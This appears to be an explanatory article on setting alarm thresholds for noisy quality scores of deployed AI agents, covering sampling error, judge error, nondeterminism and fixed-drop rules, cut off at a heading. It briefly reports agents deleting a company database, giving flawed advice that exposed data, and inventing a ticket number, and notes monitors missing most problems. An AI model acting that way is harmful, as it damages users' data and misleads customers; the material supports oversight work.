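# Setting alarm thresholds on noisy behavioral scores of deployed AI agents

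## What does an alarm on an agent's behavior do?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to do tasks in several steps. A language model decides on each step, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents. Some of these agents prepared insurance approvals for clinicians, helped sales staff with customer care or sorted incidents for software engineers.

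A deployed agent may get worse after the supplier updates its model, someone edits its instructions, or a tool starts returning different results. Operators therefore keep scoring their agents after release, and many want an alarm that goes off when the scores show a decline. But the scores also fluctuate when nothing has changed, so a sensitive alarm will sometimes call people out unnecessarily. Making it less sensitive reduces these false alarms but can leave a real decline undetected for days.

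### Scores and where they come from

A behavioral score is a number that summarizes how an agent behaved over a set of sessions or test tasks. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* sorts the usual scores into four families: output quality (whether answers are relevant and accurate), safety (how often the agent invents facts or breaks its rules), efficiency (whether it finishes tasks and its tool calls succeed) and business outcome (whether users are satisfied). The right weighting depends on the agent's job. For a support agent, customer satisfaction might count more than efficiency.

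Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three kinds of grader. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. People set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, can grade open-ended conversations at scale, but it can give the same conversation different grades and needs checking against human graders. Of the 31 builders of deployed agents who answered Pan and colleagues' survey question about evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% an LLM judge and 42% fixed rules. Every team they interviewed that used an LLM judge also had people review some of its output. An alarm that has to work overnight will mostly rely on automated grades, so the judge's errors become part of the score.

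Operators can get scores by grading a sample of real sessions; AWS's *Evaluation types* gives 10% of all sessions as an example. They can also test the agent by rerunning a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic suggests building this set from tasks the agent has already mastered, so that it passes nearly all of them, and running it continuously "to catch any drift".

A fixed test set keeps the questions the same, which makes a falling score easier to interpret, but it can create false confidence if real users ask for other things. Live sessions show what users actually get, but they have no answer key, their scores are noisier, and any problem has already reached customers by the time it appears on the dashboard. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no curated test set and relied on production monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on live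 traffic).

### A support agent with an 80% pass rate

In an example with invented figures, a customer-support agent for an online shop handles 1,500 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's whole exchange with the agent. The operator has an LLM judge mark one in ten sessions as pass or fail, which gives 150 scored sessions a day, or 50 in each eight-hour window. Normally 80% pass, so a typical window contains 40 passes and 10 failures. The eight-hour window comes from AWS's announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, which gives the example of an alert on politeness scores that fall by more than 10 percent over eight hours.

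Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling a refund request from a frustrated customer. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, the agent must have verified the customer's identity, and the conversation must take no more than ten turns. A model then grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. An operator who wants a single pass-or-fail result can require all of these at once. That standard is strict, so a normal pass rate of 80% is unsurprising.

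Now suppose one night's window has 36 passes out of 50, or 72%. The agent may have become worse. A lasting change in the agent's behavior, sudden or gradual, is called drift. Or the agent may be behaving as it did last week, but the night's sample happened to contain more hard cases or the judge graded a little more harshly. A change in the score without a change in behavior is called measurement noise.

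To tell them apart, the operator needs a window, a baseline and a threshold. The window is the stretch of time or number of sessions over which scores are averaged. The baseline is the level with which new scores are compared, together with their normal spread around it. Here, that is 80%, plus or minus the usual variation for a window of 50. The threshold is the value at which the alarm goes off, whether the operator applies it to the score itself or to a statistic computed from it.

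There is no accepted standard for these choices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists setting performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice, and detecting drift among the known obstacles. The paper draws on three workshops and 87 papers and was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

"Drift" here means a change in the agent, which includes its tools as well as its model. If a search index loses half its pages and the agent starts giving wrong answers, that is drift. The pass rate can also fall without drift, for example when the holiday season brings harder questions but the agent handles each kind of question as well as before. Statisticians often count a change in the incoming questions as drift too. An operator may want to know about both kinds of change, but rolling back a recent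 update can help only when the agent has changed.

### The alarm as a stopping rule

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a compact description of what any such alarm does. The paper is a short position piece by a statistician and reports no experiments, but its notation covers nearly every rule an operator might consider. Each completed interaction yields a score: call them $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3$ and so on. After each one, the monitor computes a statistic $W_t$ from all the scores so far. The alarm time is the first moment at which that statistic exceeds a limit $b$:

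$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}$$

"inf" means the earliest such $t$. Statisticians call $\tau$ a stopping time because the decision to stop at any moment depends only on what has been observed by then. In the simplest model, the scores follow one distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The operator picks $b$ so that false alarms are rare under the old distribution, and hopes the alarm comes soon after the change.

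For the support agent, let $Z$ be 1 for a failed session and 0 for a pass, and let $W$ be the number of failures in the latest complete window. With $b = 15$, the alarm goes off at the end of the first window with 16 or more failures, or a pass rate of 68% or lower. This $W$ uses no data from earlier windows. Other statistics do, such as those in change-point detectors (rules that combine successive scores to find when a series changed).

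Xie adds that successive scores may depend on one another, which matters particularly for agents. Users adapt to earlier answers, and feedback alters later sessions. A limit that assumes independent sessions can then give more false alarms than its designer expected.

An alarm shows only that the statistic crossed its limit, and someone then has to find out why. Xie lists possible responses: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, or suspending the affected feature. Not every operator has chosen among these in advance. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe found it unclear what the plan is once a monitor has flagged an anomaly.

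### False alarms against delay

If the agent has not changed, silence is correct and any alarm is a false alarm. If the agent has drifted, the alarm may come in time to be useful, come late, or fail to come before the harm is done, which is a miss. Whether a slow alarm counts as late or as a miss depends on the operator's deadline, since a lasting drop in the score will eventually set off almost any reasonable rule.

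Two quantities summarize how a rule performs. The average run length is the average number of observations or windows before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from the start of a drift to the alarm. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) formally defines the average run length as the expected alarm time if the change never comes, and gives one standard measure of delay as the expected alarm time if the change is present from the start. A stricter measure takes the worst case over every time the change could begin and everything observed before it.

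The support agent illustrates the tradeoff between the two. Suppose its true pass rate drops from 80% to 70% at the start of a window and stays there. The table compares the limit of 15 failures with a more lenient limit of 18. It assumes that sessions are independent and that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which is optimistic because real scores usually vary more.

| | Alarm above 15 failures (pass rate 68% or lower) | Alarm above 18 failures (pass rate 62% or lower) |
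|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in one window | 3.1% | 0.25% |
| Average run length | 32 windows (about 11 days) | 400 windows (about 130 days) |
| Chance of an alarm within a day of the drop | 82% | 37% |
| Chance of no alarm after three days | under 1% | 26% |
| Average detection delay | 2.3 windows (19 hours) | 7.1 windows (57 hours) |

Raising the limit by three failures makes false alarms about twelve times rarer but triples the average delay. With a three-day deadline, it also raises the risk of a miss from negligible to about one in four.

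A healthy agent and a degraded one can produce the same number of failures. In a window of 50 sessions, a healthy agent with an 80% success rate sometimes fails 16 times, and a degraded agent with a 70% success rate often fails only 13 times. Any limit on this count will therefore flag some healthy windows and miss some degraded ones. Raising the limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more degraded windows. The operator can reduce both kinds of error only by grading more sessions, making the grades less noisy, or using a statistic that extracts more information from the same scores, and even then has to trade one kind against the other.

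Which limit is better depends on consequences that the table leaves out. If each false alarm takes an engineer ten minutes, one every 11 days hardly matters. If the alarm automatically takes the agent offline and sends 1,500 customers a day to a queue for human staff, the operator might reasonably accept the longer delay to get fewer false alarms.

### Single grave acts

So far we have considered changes in the agent's average behavior, but a serious failure can happen in a single session. *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) reports that a coding agent working on a routine task for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's database and its backups with a single request to another system. If the support agent had done something comparable in one of its 50 scored sessions and otherwise performed normally, that window's pass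 rate would have fallen from 80% to 78%, too small a drop for any usable threshold on the average to detect. With only one session in ten graded, there is also a 90% chance that the judge would never see such a session.

A grave act calls for an incident rule, which names a type of event and the response that a single occurrence triggers. Companies already treat other failures this way. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee at Meta acted on an agent's flawed advice and exposed large amounts of data to unauthorized engineers for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. The rating reflected the severity of that one event, not the agent's average quality that week.

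An incident rule has to cover every session rather than a sample, and for irreversible actions it should ideally apply before they take effect. AWS describes a control that checks each tool call before it runs and, in its example, allows only refunds below $200. This works for actions that someone thought to list, but it helps less with something like a false statement to a customer, which only a reader or a judge can recognize.

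Some behavior belongs under both kinds of rule. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Facebook's AI support agent invented a ticket number for a customer in April 2026. An operator could reasonably treat a single case like this as an incident and investigate it the same day. They could also track the share of sessions with invented details. A rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would be drift, and detecting it would require a threshold and many graded sessions.

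Incident rules are of little use against ordinary drift. When the support agent's success rate falls from 80% to 70%, each window has about five more failed sessions. Those five may look just like the usual ten, so someone reading them one at a time would have no grounds to raise an alarm.

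## How much does a score move when the agent has not changed?

The support agent can pass only 36 of 50 sessions in a night without having changed. If it still has an 80% chance of passing each session, 11% of its 50-session windows will contain 36 passes or fewer by chance. At three windows a day, that is roughly one every three days.

An unchanged agent's score varies by chance with the questions customers ask, the model's random sampling, small differences in computation and the judge's grading. Test machines and the time of day can also shift scores. Grading more sessions averages out some of these effects but not all.

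### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. For scores that are either pass or fail, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the pass rate and $n$ the number of sessions. For one of the support agent's windows, this gives $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} = 0.057$, or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a healthy window can score anywhere from 69% to 91%. For a whole day's 150 sessions, the standard error is 3.3 points.

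Pass rates near 100% fluctuate less. An agent that passes 98% of its tasks has a standard error of 2 points at $n = 50$. This is one reason to use test sets made from tasks the agent has already mastered.

A session may fail because of a hard question, an unlucky choice by the model or a harsh grade. As long as these causes vary independently from session to session, the formula already accounts for them, and adding an allowance for the model's randomness would count it twice. The formula is inaccurate when something affects many sessions together, or when the operator keeps rerunning the same tasks.

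### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

Reruns need a different calculation because part of the noise comes from the choice of tasks. Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{n}$$

The between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. The within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much the result varies when the agent attempts the same task repeatedly.

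Suppose half of the support agent's sessions are simple questions that it gets right 95% of the time, and the other half are harder questions that it gets right 65% of the time. The between-task variance is then 0.0225 and the within-task variance is 0.1375. Now suppose the agent always succeeds on 80% of questions and always fails on the other 20%. The between-task variance is then 0.16 and the within-task variance is zero. The total variance is 0.16 in both cases, so the average score over a window of 50 new sessions has a standard error of 5.7 points in both.

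With a fixed set of 50 test tasks, the score of the agent with varying success would move by about 5.2 points from one run to the next, while the agent that always succeeds or always fails on a given task would get the same score every night. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that rerunning a test shows only this within-task noise, which he calls prediction noise. He warns researchers against using it as their only error bar, because a different set of equally good questions could have given a different score. The warning matters less for an alarm, which only has to show whether the agent has changed on these particular tasks, than for an operator who wants to say how well the agent serves customers in general.

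Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how the variance divides. They gave agents questions from two benchmarks, mostly 64 times each, and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the figure ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. Besides the model's own inconsistency, the within-task part includes variation from the LLM judge and from counting any attempt that ran over two minutes as wrong.

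The result closest to the support agent is GPT-5 on FRAMES, with 77% accuracy and a correlation of 0.50. If the support agent's variance were also split evenly between tasks and reruns, its score on a fixed 50-task set would have a standard error of 4.0 points from one rerun to the next. Averaging four attempts at each task would halve that error. An operator can do this with test tasks but not with real customer sessions, because each happens only once.

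### Random choices, even at temperature 0

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

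An unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

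An unchanged agent can give different answers because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable. An operator using a supplier's server can't control how many other people are using it. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting the computations so that batch size no longer affected the results, but in a separate speed test the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

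A small difference in wording can be harmless in a single answer, but each step an agent takes builds on the earlier ones, so the difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same agent to fix the same problem in the web framework Django, both at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. After that, one attempt searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

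### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

That example comes from the largest of these repeated-run studies. Bjarnason and colleagues used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to resolve real problems reported on GitHub and automated tests check the result. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models with two scaffolds (the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls), each at its recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

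Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations, which are a better guide to a typical run, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The table compares some of them with the values the simple formula gives at $n = 500$.

| Model, scaffold and temperature | Average score | Observed standard deviation | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent, 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
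| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent, 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

For the configuration that averaged 31.4%, the observed spread is about half of what the formula gives, because the formula includes variation from drawing easier or harder tasks, and here the tasks never changed. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value for this configuration could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Even the top of that range is below the formula's 2.1, and the observed spread was below the formula's figure in all 12 configurations. An operator who reruns a fixed test set but estimates the noise with the simple formula will probably set the threshold too leniently and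 miss drops that the test could have caught.

It is hard to guess in advance how much too lenient a threshold based on the formula will be. The observed spread was 42% of the formula's value for one configuration and 97% for another, even though both used the same model and tasks. The operator would do better to rerun the task set several times while the agent is stable and measure the spread directly.

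DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved many tasks on some attempts but not others. It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six comparisons and rose in four, though with ten runs each the increases may be due to chance. Two runs of the same agent did stay identical for longer. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, but that is still very early in a long task. The lower temperature also cut this agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

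Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, on theoretical grounds. A lower temperature may make the model always right on a question it would otherwise get right 70% of the time, and always wrong on one it would get right 30% of the time. Within-task variance then becomes between-task variance. This doesn't reduce the noise in live sessions, which happen once each, because the total variance is still 0.16 if the average pass rate stays at 80%.

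### Why one score can look steadier than another

The benchmark in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) appears much less noisy. It tests a coding agent on 16 scenarios, each run once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one. Across five runs of the same agent, the quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, although each run had just 32 sessions.

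Results for individual sessions were less steady. The agent passed the automated checks all five times in 15 of the 32 sessions, failed all five times in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. These counts imply that the pass rate on the automated checks would move by about 6 points from run to run. The index is steadier because it averages six scores, five of which come from an LLM judge that can give partial credit. A change in any one score moves the index by only a sixth as much.

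A real decline in a single score also shrinks to a sixth of its size in the index. If the agent's pass rate on the checks fell by 12 points and the judge's scores stayed the same, the index would fall by 2. A steady composite helps detect broad declines, but it may be worse than its noisiest component at detecting a decline in that component. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance in the index to the automated checks, so most of the index's movement came from whether the agent finished borderline tasks.

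*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared run-to-run noise with the effect of deliberate changes. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to predict how RNA folds. The researchers varied the instructions, model size, time limit and two other settings, which gave 432 configurations, and ran each one five times per task. Across three tasks, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the other 46% came from changes in configuration.

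The 54% can't be compared directly with the intraclass correlation, which sets run-to-run noise against differences between tasks, but it does suggest how easily a single before-and-after comparison can mislead. The configurations included agents with no guidance and agents with a full recipe, a far bigger difference than most edits to a deployed agent's instructions would make. The noise also varied with the task and was lower for configurations with higher scores, so the 54% may overstate the noise for a well-tuned agent.

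### Several sessions from one user

In live traffic, the simple formula more often understates the noise. Suppose a customer whose parcel is lost contacts the support agent five times in one night. If the agent can't handle her case, it will probably fail all five sessions, and the operator will learn little more from five failures than from one.

Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of scores within a cluster. If each user contributes $m$ sessions and the correlation between one user's sessions is $\rho$, the result simplifies to

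$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = SE \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 50 sessions come from ten users, five each, and sessions from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 5.7 to 8.4 points. The 50 sessions then give about as much precision as 23 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would give only as much as ten.

The effect in real tests ranges from slight to very large. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The calculation requires only a label showing which scores belong together, and the Python library presented in *evalci* (2026) provides such methods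 for language model evaluations.

Sampling one session in ten at random partly protects the support agent's score from clusters of sessions by the same customer, because the judge will seldom score more than one or two of them. It does not help with larger clusters. A delivery company's breakdown might bring in 200 similar complaints in one night, and they will make up about the same share of the sample as of all that night's sessions.

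### Test machines

A shortage of memory can also affect many sessions at once. Coding agents install software and run programs as they work, so their scores depend partly on the machine. Segato's Anthropic study, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, used Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. It kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. The strictest of six setups stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its specified resource allowance, while the most generous had no limit. The agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setup.

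Crashes explain only part of the gap. Allowing three times the specified resources cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, the agent could use previously impossible approaches, such as installing large software packages.

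The effect depends on the task. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 problems from SWE-bench, which need less memory. A support agent that looks up orders and issues refunds would presumably be even less sensitive, although slow tools and time limits could affect it similarly. Terminal-Bench has since used Segato's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

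Running more test tasks does not remove a shift caused by the test machine. If the operator moves the nightly test to a smaller machine with too little memory, the score will show the same false decline on 5,000 tasks as on 50, and the larger sample will make the decline look more certain. The decline is measurement noise as long as customers use the agent on machines that are unaffected. If the production machines also run short of memory, customers get worse service and the change is drift.

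### What the judge gets wrong

An LLM judge makes two kinds of error. A false pass is a failed session that it marks as a pass, and a false fail is a successful session that it marks as a failure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship between the true rate $\theta$ and the measured rate $p$:

$$p = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

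The sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of successful sessions that the judge passes, and the specificity $q_0$ is the share of unsuccessful sessions that it fails.

Suppose the support agent's judge fails 5% of successful sessions and passes 20% of failed ones. If 80 out of 100 sessions are truly successful, the judge passes on average 76 of them and 4 of the 20 failures. The measured rate is 80%, which matches the true rate because the errors cancel. If the agent gets worse and only 70 sessions succeed, the judge passes on average 66.5 of them and 6 of the 30 failures. The measured rate is then 72.5%, a drop of 7.5 points when the true drop is 10.

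The judge's errors shrink any drop in the true success rate by a factor of $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.75. Of every ten sessions that turn from success to failure, the judge would have passed 9.5 on average before and still passes 2 afterwards, so it registers a drop of 7.5 instead of 10. The judge still marks each session pass or fail, so the standard error at an 80% pass rate remains 5.7 points. The alarm is therefore less sensitive, because the drop is smaller and the noise is not.

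Judges' measured error rates differ widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 pairs labeled similar and 91 of the 94 labeled dissimilar, which gives a factor of 0.84 (61/70 + 91/94 − 1). If a judge graded support sessions this accurately, a true 10-point drop would appear as an 8.4-point drop.

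Judging long conversations may be much harder. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring deployed agents in multi-turn transactions caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If the same proportion applied to individual sessions, and the judge never flagged a good one, the factor would be 0.2. A 10-point rise in bad sessions would then appear as a 2-point rise, well inside the noise of a 50-session window. This is only an illustration, because the study counted kinds of problem rather than sessions and did not measure how often the judge flagged good work. Still, the low catch rate is a good reason not to be reassured by a dashboard that shows almost no problems.

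A judge's accuracy can also vary with the material it scores. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. Its error rate was 2.3% for MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. If the support agent's customers start asking about a product line that the judge scores less accurately, the pass rate may move even though the agent answers as well as before.

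An operator who has people grade a sample of sessions can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the usual correction, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Correcting for the judge's errors makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't make a drop easier to detect. Dividing by 0.75 turns the measured 7.5-point drop back into 10 points, but it also raises the standard error from 5.7 points to 7.5. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates adds more noise. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. It can also fail when there are too few human labels. With only three labeled examples of nonexistent items for MovieLens, the catalog study's correction produced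 rates below zero in three of four cases.

A judge that makes errors can often still detect drift if those errors stay the same, because the baseline contains them too. Replacing the judge changes the errors. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of sessions, in which agents built on those two models had done the same tasks. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own model family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other judge's family.

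### Daily and weekly cycles

A score may depend on the time of day even when the model, the task and the grading rules are fixed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The score averaged 63% of full marks and showed no lasting trend over the three months, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages. The combined cycles moved the score by as much as 14 points from peak to trough.

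The study tentatively attributes the variation to server load. Suppliers may save computing power at busy times in ways that lower the quality of answers, but the study did not test this. Segato also mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this formally. Results from one physics problem and one older model justify checking whether the support agent's score has a cycle of this size, though they can't establish that it does. The check takes only a few weeks of scores sorted by hour and weekday.

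The mix of customer requests can also change over the day, which moves the score even if the model performs equally well around the clock. Suppose the support agent passes 90% of routine questions and 60% of disputes. In the two daytime windows, a quarter of sessions are disputes, so the expected pass rate is 82.5%. At night, half are disputes and the expected rate is 75%. The average over the day is still 80%.

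In this case, the night with 36 passes out of 50 is ordinary, because 36% of healthy nights would be that bad or worse. An alarm set to go off above 15 failures would go off falsely on 16% of healthy nights, compared with 3% if the pass rate were always 80%. Grading all 500 sessions in a window instead of 50 would cut the standard error from 5.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but the night's expected score would still be 5 points below the daily average.

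## Can a fixed drop separate real drift from noise?

The simplest alarm goes off when a score falls by a fixed amount. The AWS example that the support agent's eight-hour window comes from triggers an immediate alert when politeness scores fall by more than 10 percent. AWS uses the example only to illustrate its evaluation service and doesn't specify a baseline or a number of sessions. In AWS's instructions for setting up such alarms, the user chooses the threshold.

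Suppose the operator applies this rule to the support agent's pass rate, with its usual 80% as the baseline. A 10% drop is 8 points, so the threshold is 72%, or 36 passes out of 50. As calculated earlier, an unchanged agent scores that low by chance in one window in nine, or about every three days.

With so few sessions, the exact wording of the rule affects the false alarm rate. Arroyo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* describes an alert when satisfaction scores "drop 10% over eight hours", which includes a score of exactly 72%. AWS's wording, "more than 10 percent", excludes it, so the alarm fires only at 35 passes or fewer. That lowers the false alarm rate to 6.1%, or one false alarm every five and a half days. The calculations below use Arroyo's wording.

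### Fifty sessions or five hundred

The judge could grade all 500 sessions in each window instead of one in ten. The table shows how often the 72% threshold sets off the alarm at each volume if sessions are independent.

| True pass rate | Alarm with 50 scored sessions | Alarm with 500 scored sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 11% of windows | 0.001% |
| 76% | 30% | 2% |
| 72% | 55% | 52% |
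| 68% | 77% | 98% |

With 500 sessions, sampling noise alone would cause a false alarm only about once in 80 years. Something like a delivery company's breakdown would set off the alarm much sooner.

The alarm is now too insensitive. If the true pass rate falls by 4 points, to 76%, the alarm goes off in only 2% of windows, and the first alarm takes 15 days on average. Sixty more customers a day get a failed session, so about 900 are affected by then. With the same scores, a threshold of 75.6% would catch the 4-point drop within a day 82% of the time and give one false alarm about every five weeks.

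If the true pass rate is exactly 72%, the alarm goes off in about half of all windows at either volume, because the measured rate is about as likely to land above 72% as below it. Grading more sessions therefore doesn't make a 10% threshold reliable at catching 10% drops.

Operators who follow the same sampling advice can easily end up with very different false alarm rates. Arroyo recommends grading 10% of sessions for agents that handle between 1,000 and 10,000 a day, which gives between 33 and 333 scored sessions per eight-hour window. For an agent with an 80% pass rate, an alarm set at a 10% drop would go off falsely in one window in nine with 33 scored sessions, and in one in 5,000 with 333.

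### Ten percent of what?

A 10% drop can be relative or absolute, and AWS's example could mean either. For the support agent, a relative drop of 10% would lower the score from 80% to 72%, while an absolute drop of 10 points would lower it to 70%.

The difference between a relative and an absolute threshold grows as the baseline falls. One of Arroyo's screenshots shows an agent that reached the customer's goal in 47% of conversations. With 50 scored conversations per window, an alarm set at a 10% relative drop would go off falsely in 28% of windows, and one set at a 10-point drop would do so in 7%. The same agent chose the right tool every time, so its tool-selection score would hardly ever drop 10% by chance.

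For an agent that normally passes 98% of its test tasks, either version of the rule is too insensitive. If the agent's failure rate quadruples from 2% to 8%, the alarm goes off in only 21% of 50-task windows. Applying the rule to the failure rate instead makes it too sensitive. For the support agent, a 10% rise in failure rate, from 20% to 22%, means 11 failures per window instead of 10, and 42% of healthy windows have at least 11.

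These inconsistencies mostly disappear if the operator states the threshold in standard errors:

$$\text{threshold} = p_0 - k\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline pass rate, $n$ is the number of scored sessions, and $k$ is the number of standard errors the score must fall to trigger an alarm. With $k = 2.3$, the support agent's threshold is 67% for 50 sessions and 75.9% for 500, and the false alarm rate is between 1% and 1.5% in both cases. If the spread measured while the agent was stable is larger than the square-root term, the operator should use the measured spread instead.

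### Detectable drops and important drops

A threshold set in standard errors controls false alarms, but it can still trigger an alarm for a real drop that is too small to matter. If the judge graded every session for a month, the support agent's score would be based on 45,000 sessions and have a standard error of 0.19 points. A half-point drop would then stand out clearly from the noise. But it would mean only seven or eight more failed sessions a day out of 1,500, so the operator might reasonably decide to leave the agent alone.

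A drop can also be important but hard to detect. If the pass rate falls to 70%, 150 more customers a day get a failed session. Yet with 50 scored sessions per window and a threshold of 67%, the alarm goes off in only 32% of windows.

The operator can deal with the first problem by choosing in advance the smallest drop worth acting on, and raising an alarm only when a drop is at least that large and too large to plausibly be noise. Suppose the operator requires a drop of at least 5 points and at least 2.3 standard errors. With 50 sessions, 2.3 standard errors is 13 points, so the 5-point minimum makes no difference. With 500 sessions, 2.3 standard errors is only 4.1 points, so the 5-point minimum sets the threshold.

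Such a rule misses about half of true drops of exactly 5 points, for the same reason that the 10% rule misses half of true 10% drops. To catch 5-point drops reliably, an operator has to set the second condition lower, perhaps at 3 points, and grade enough sessions to distinguish a 3-point drop from noise.

*Hunter* (Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule of this kind, used at the database company DataStax to detect changes in the speed of its software. The tool uses a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the noise in that difference, and usually requires a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It can also discard changes below a minimum size, such as 5%, because developers cannot reproduce such small changes or check that they have fixed them.

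### Fixed percentages at MongoDB

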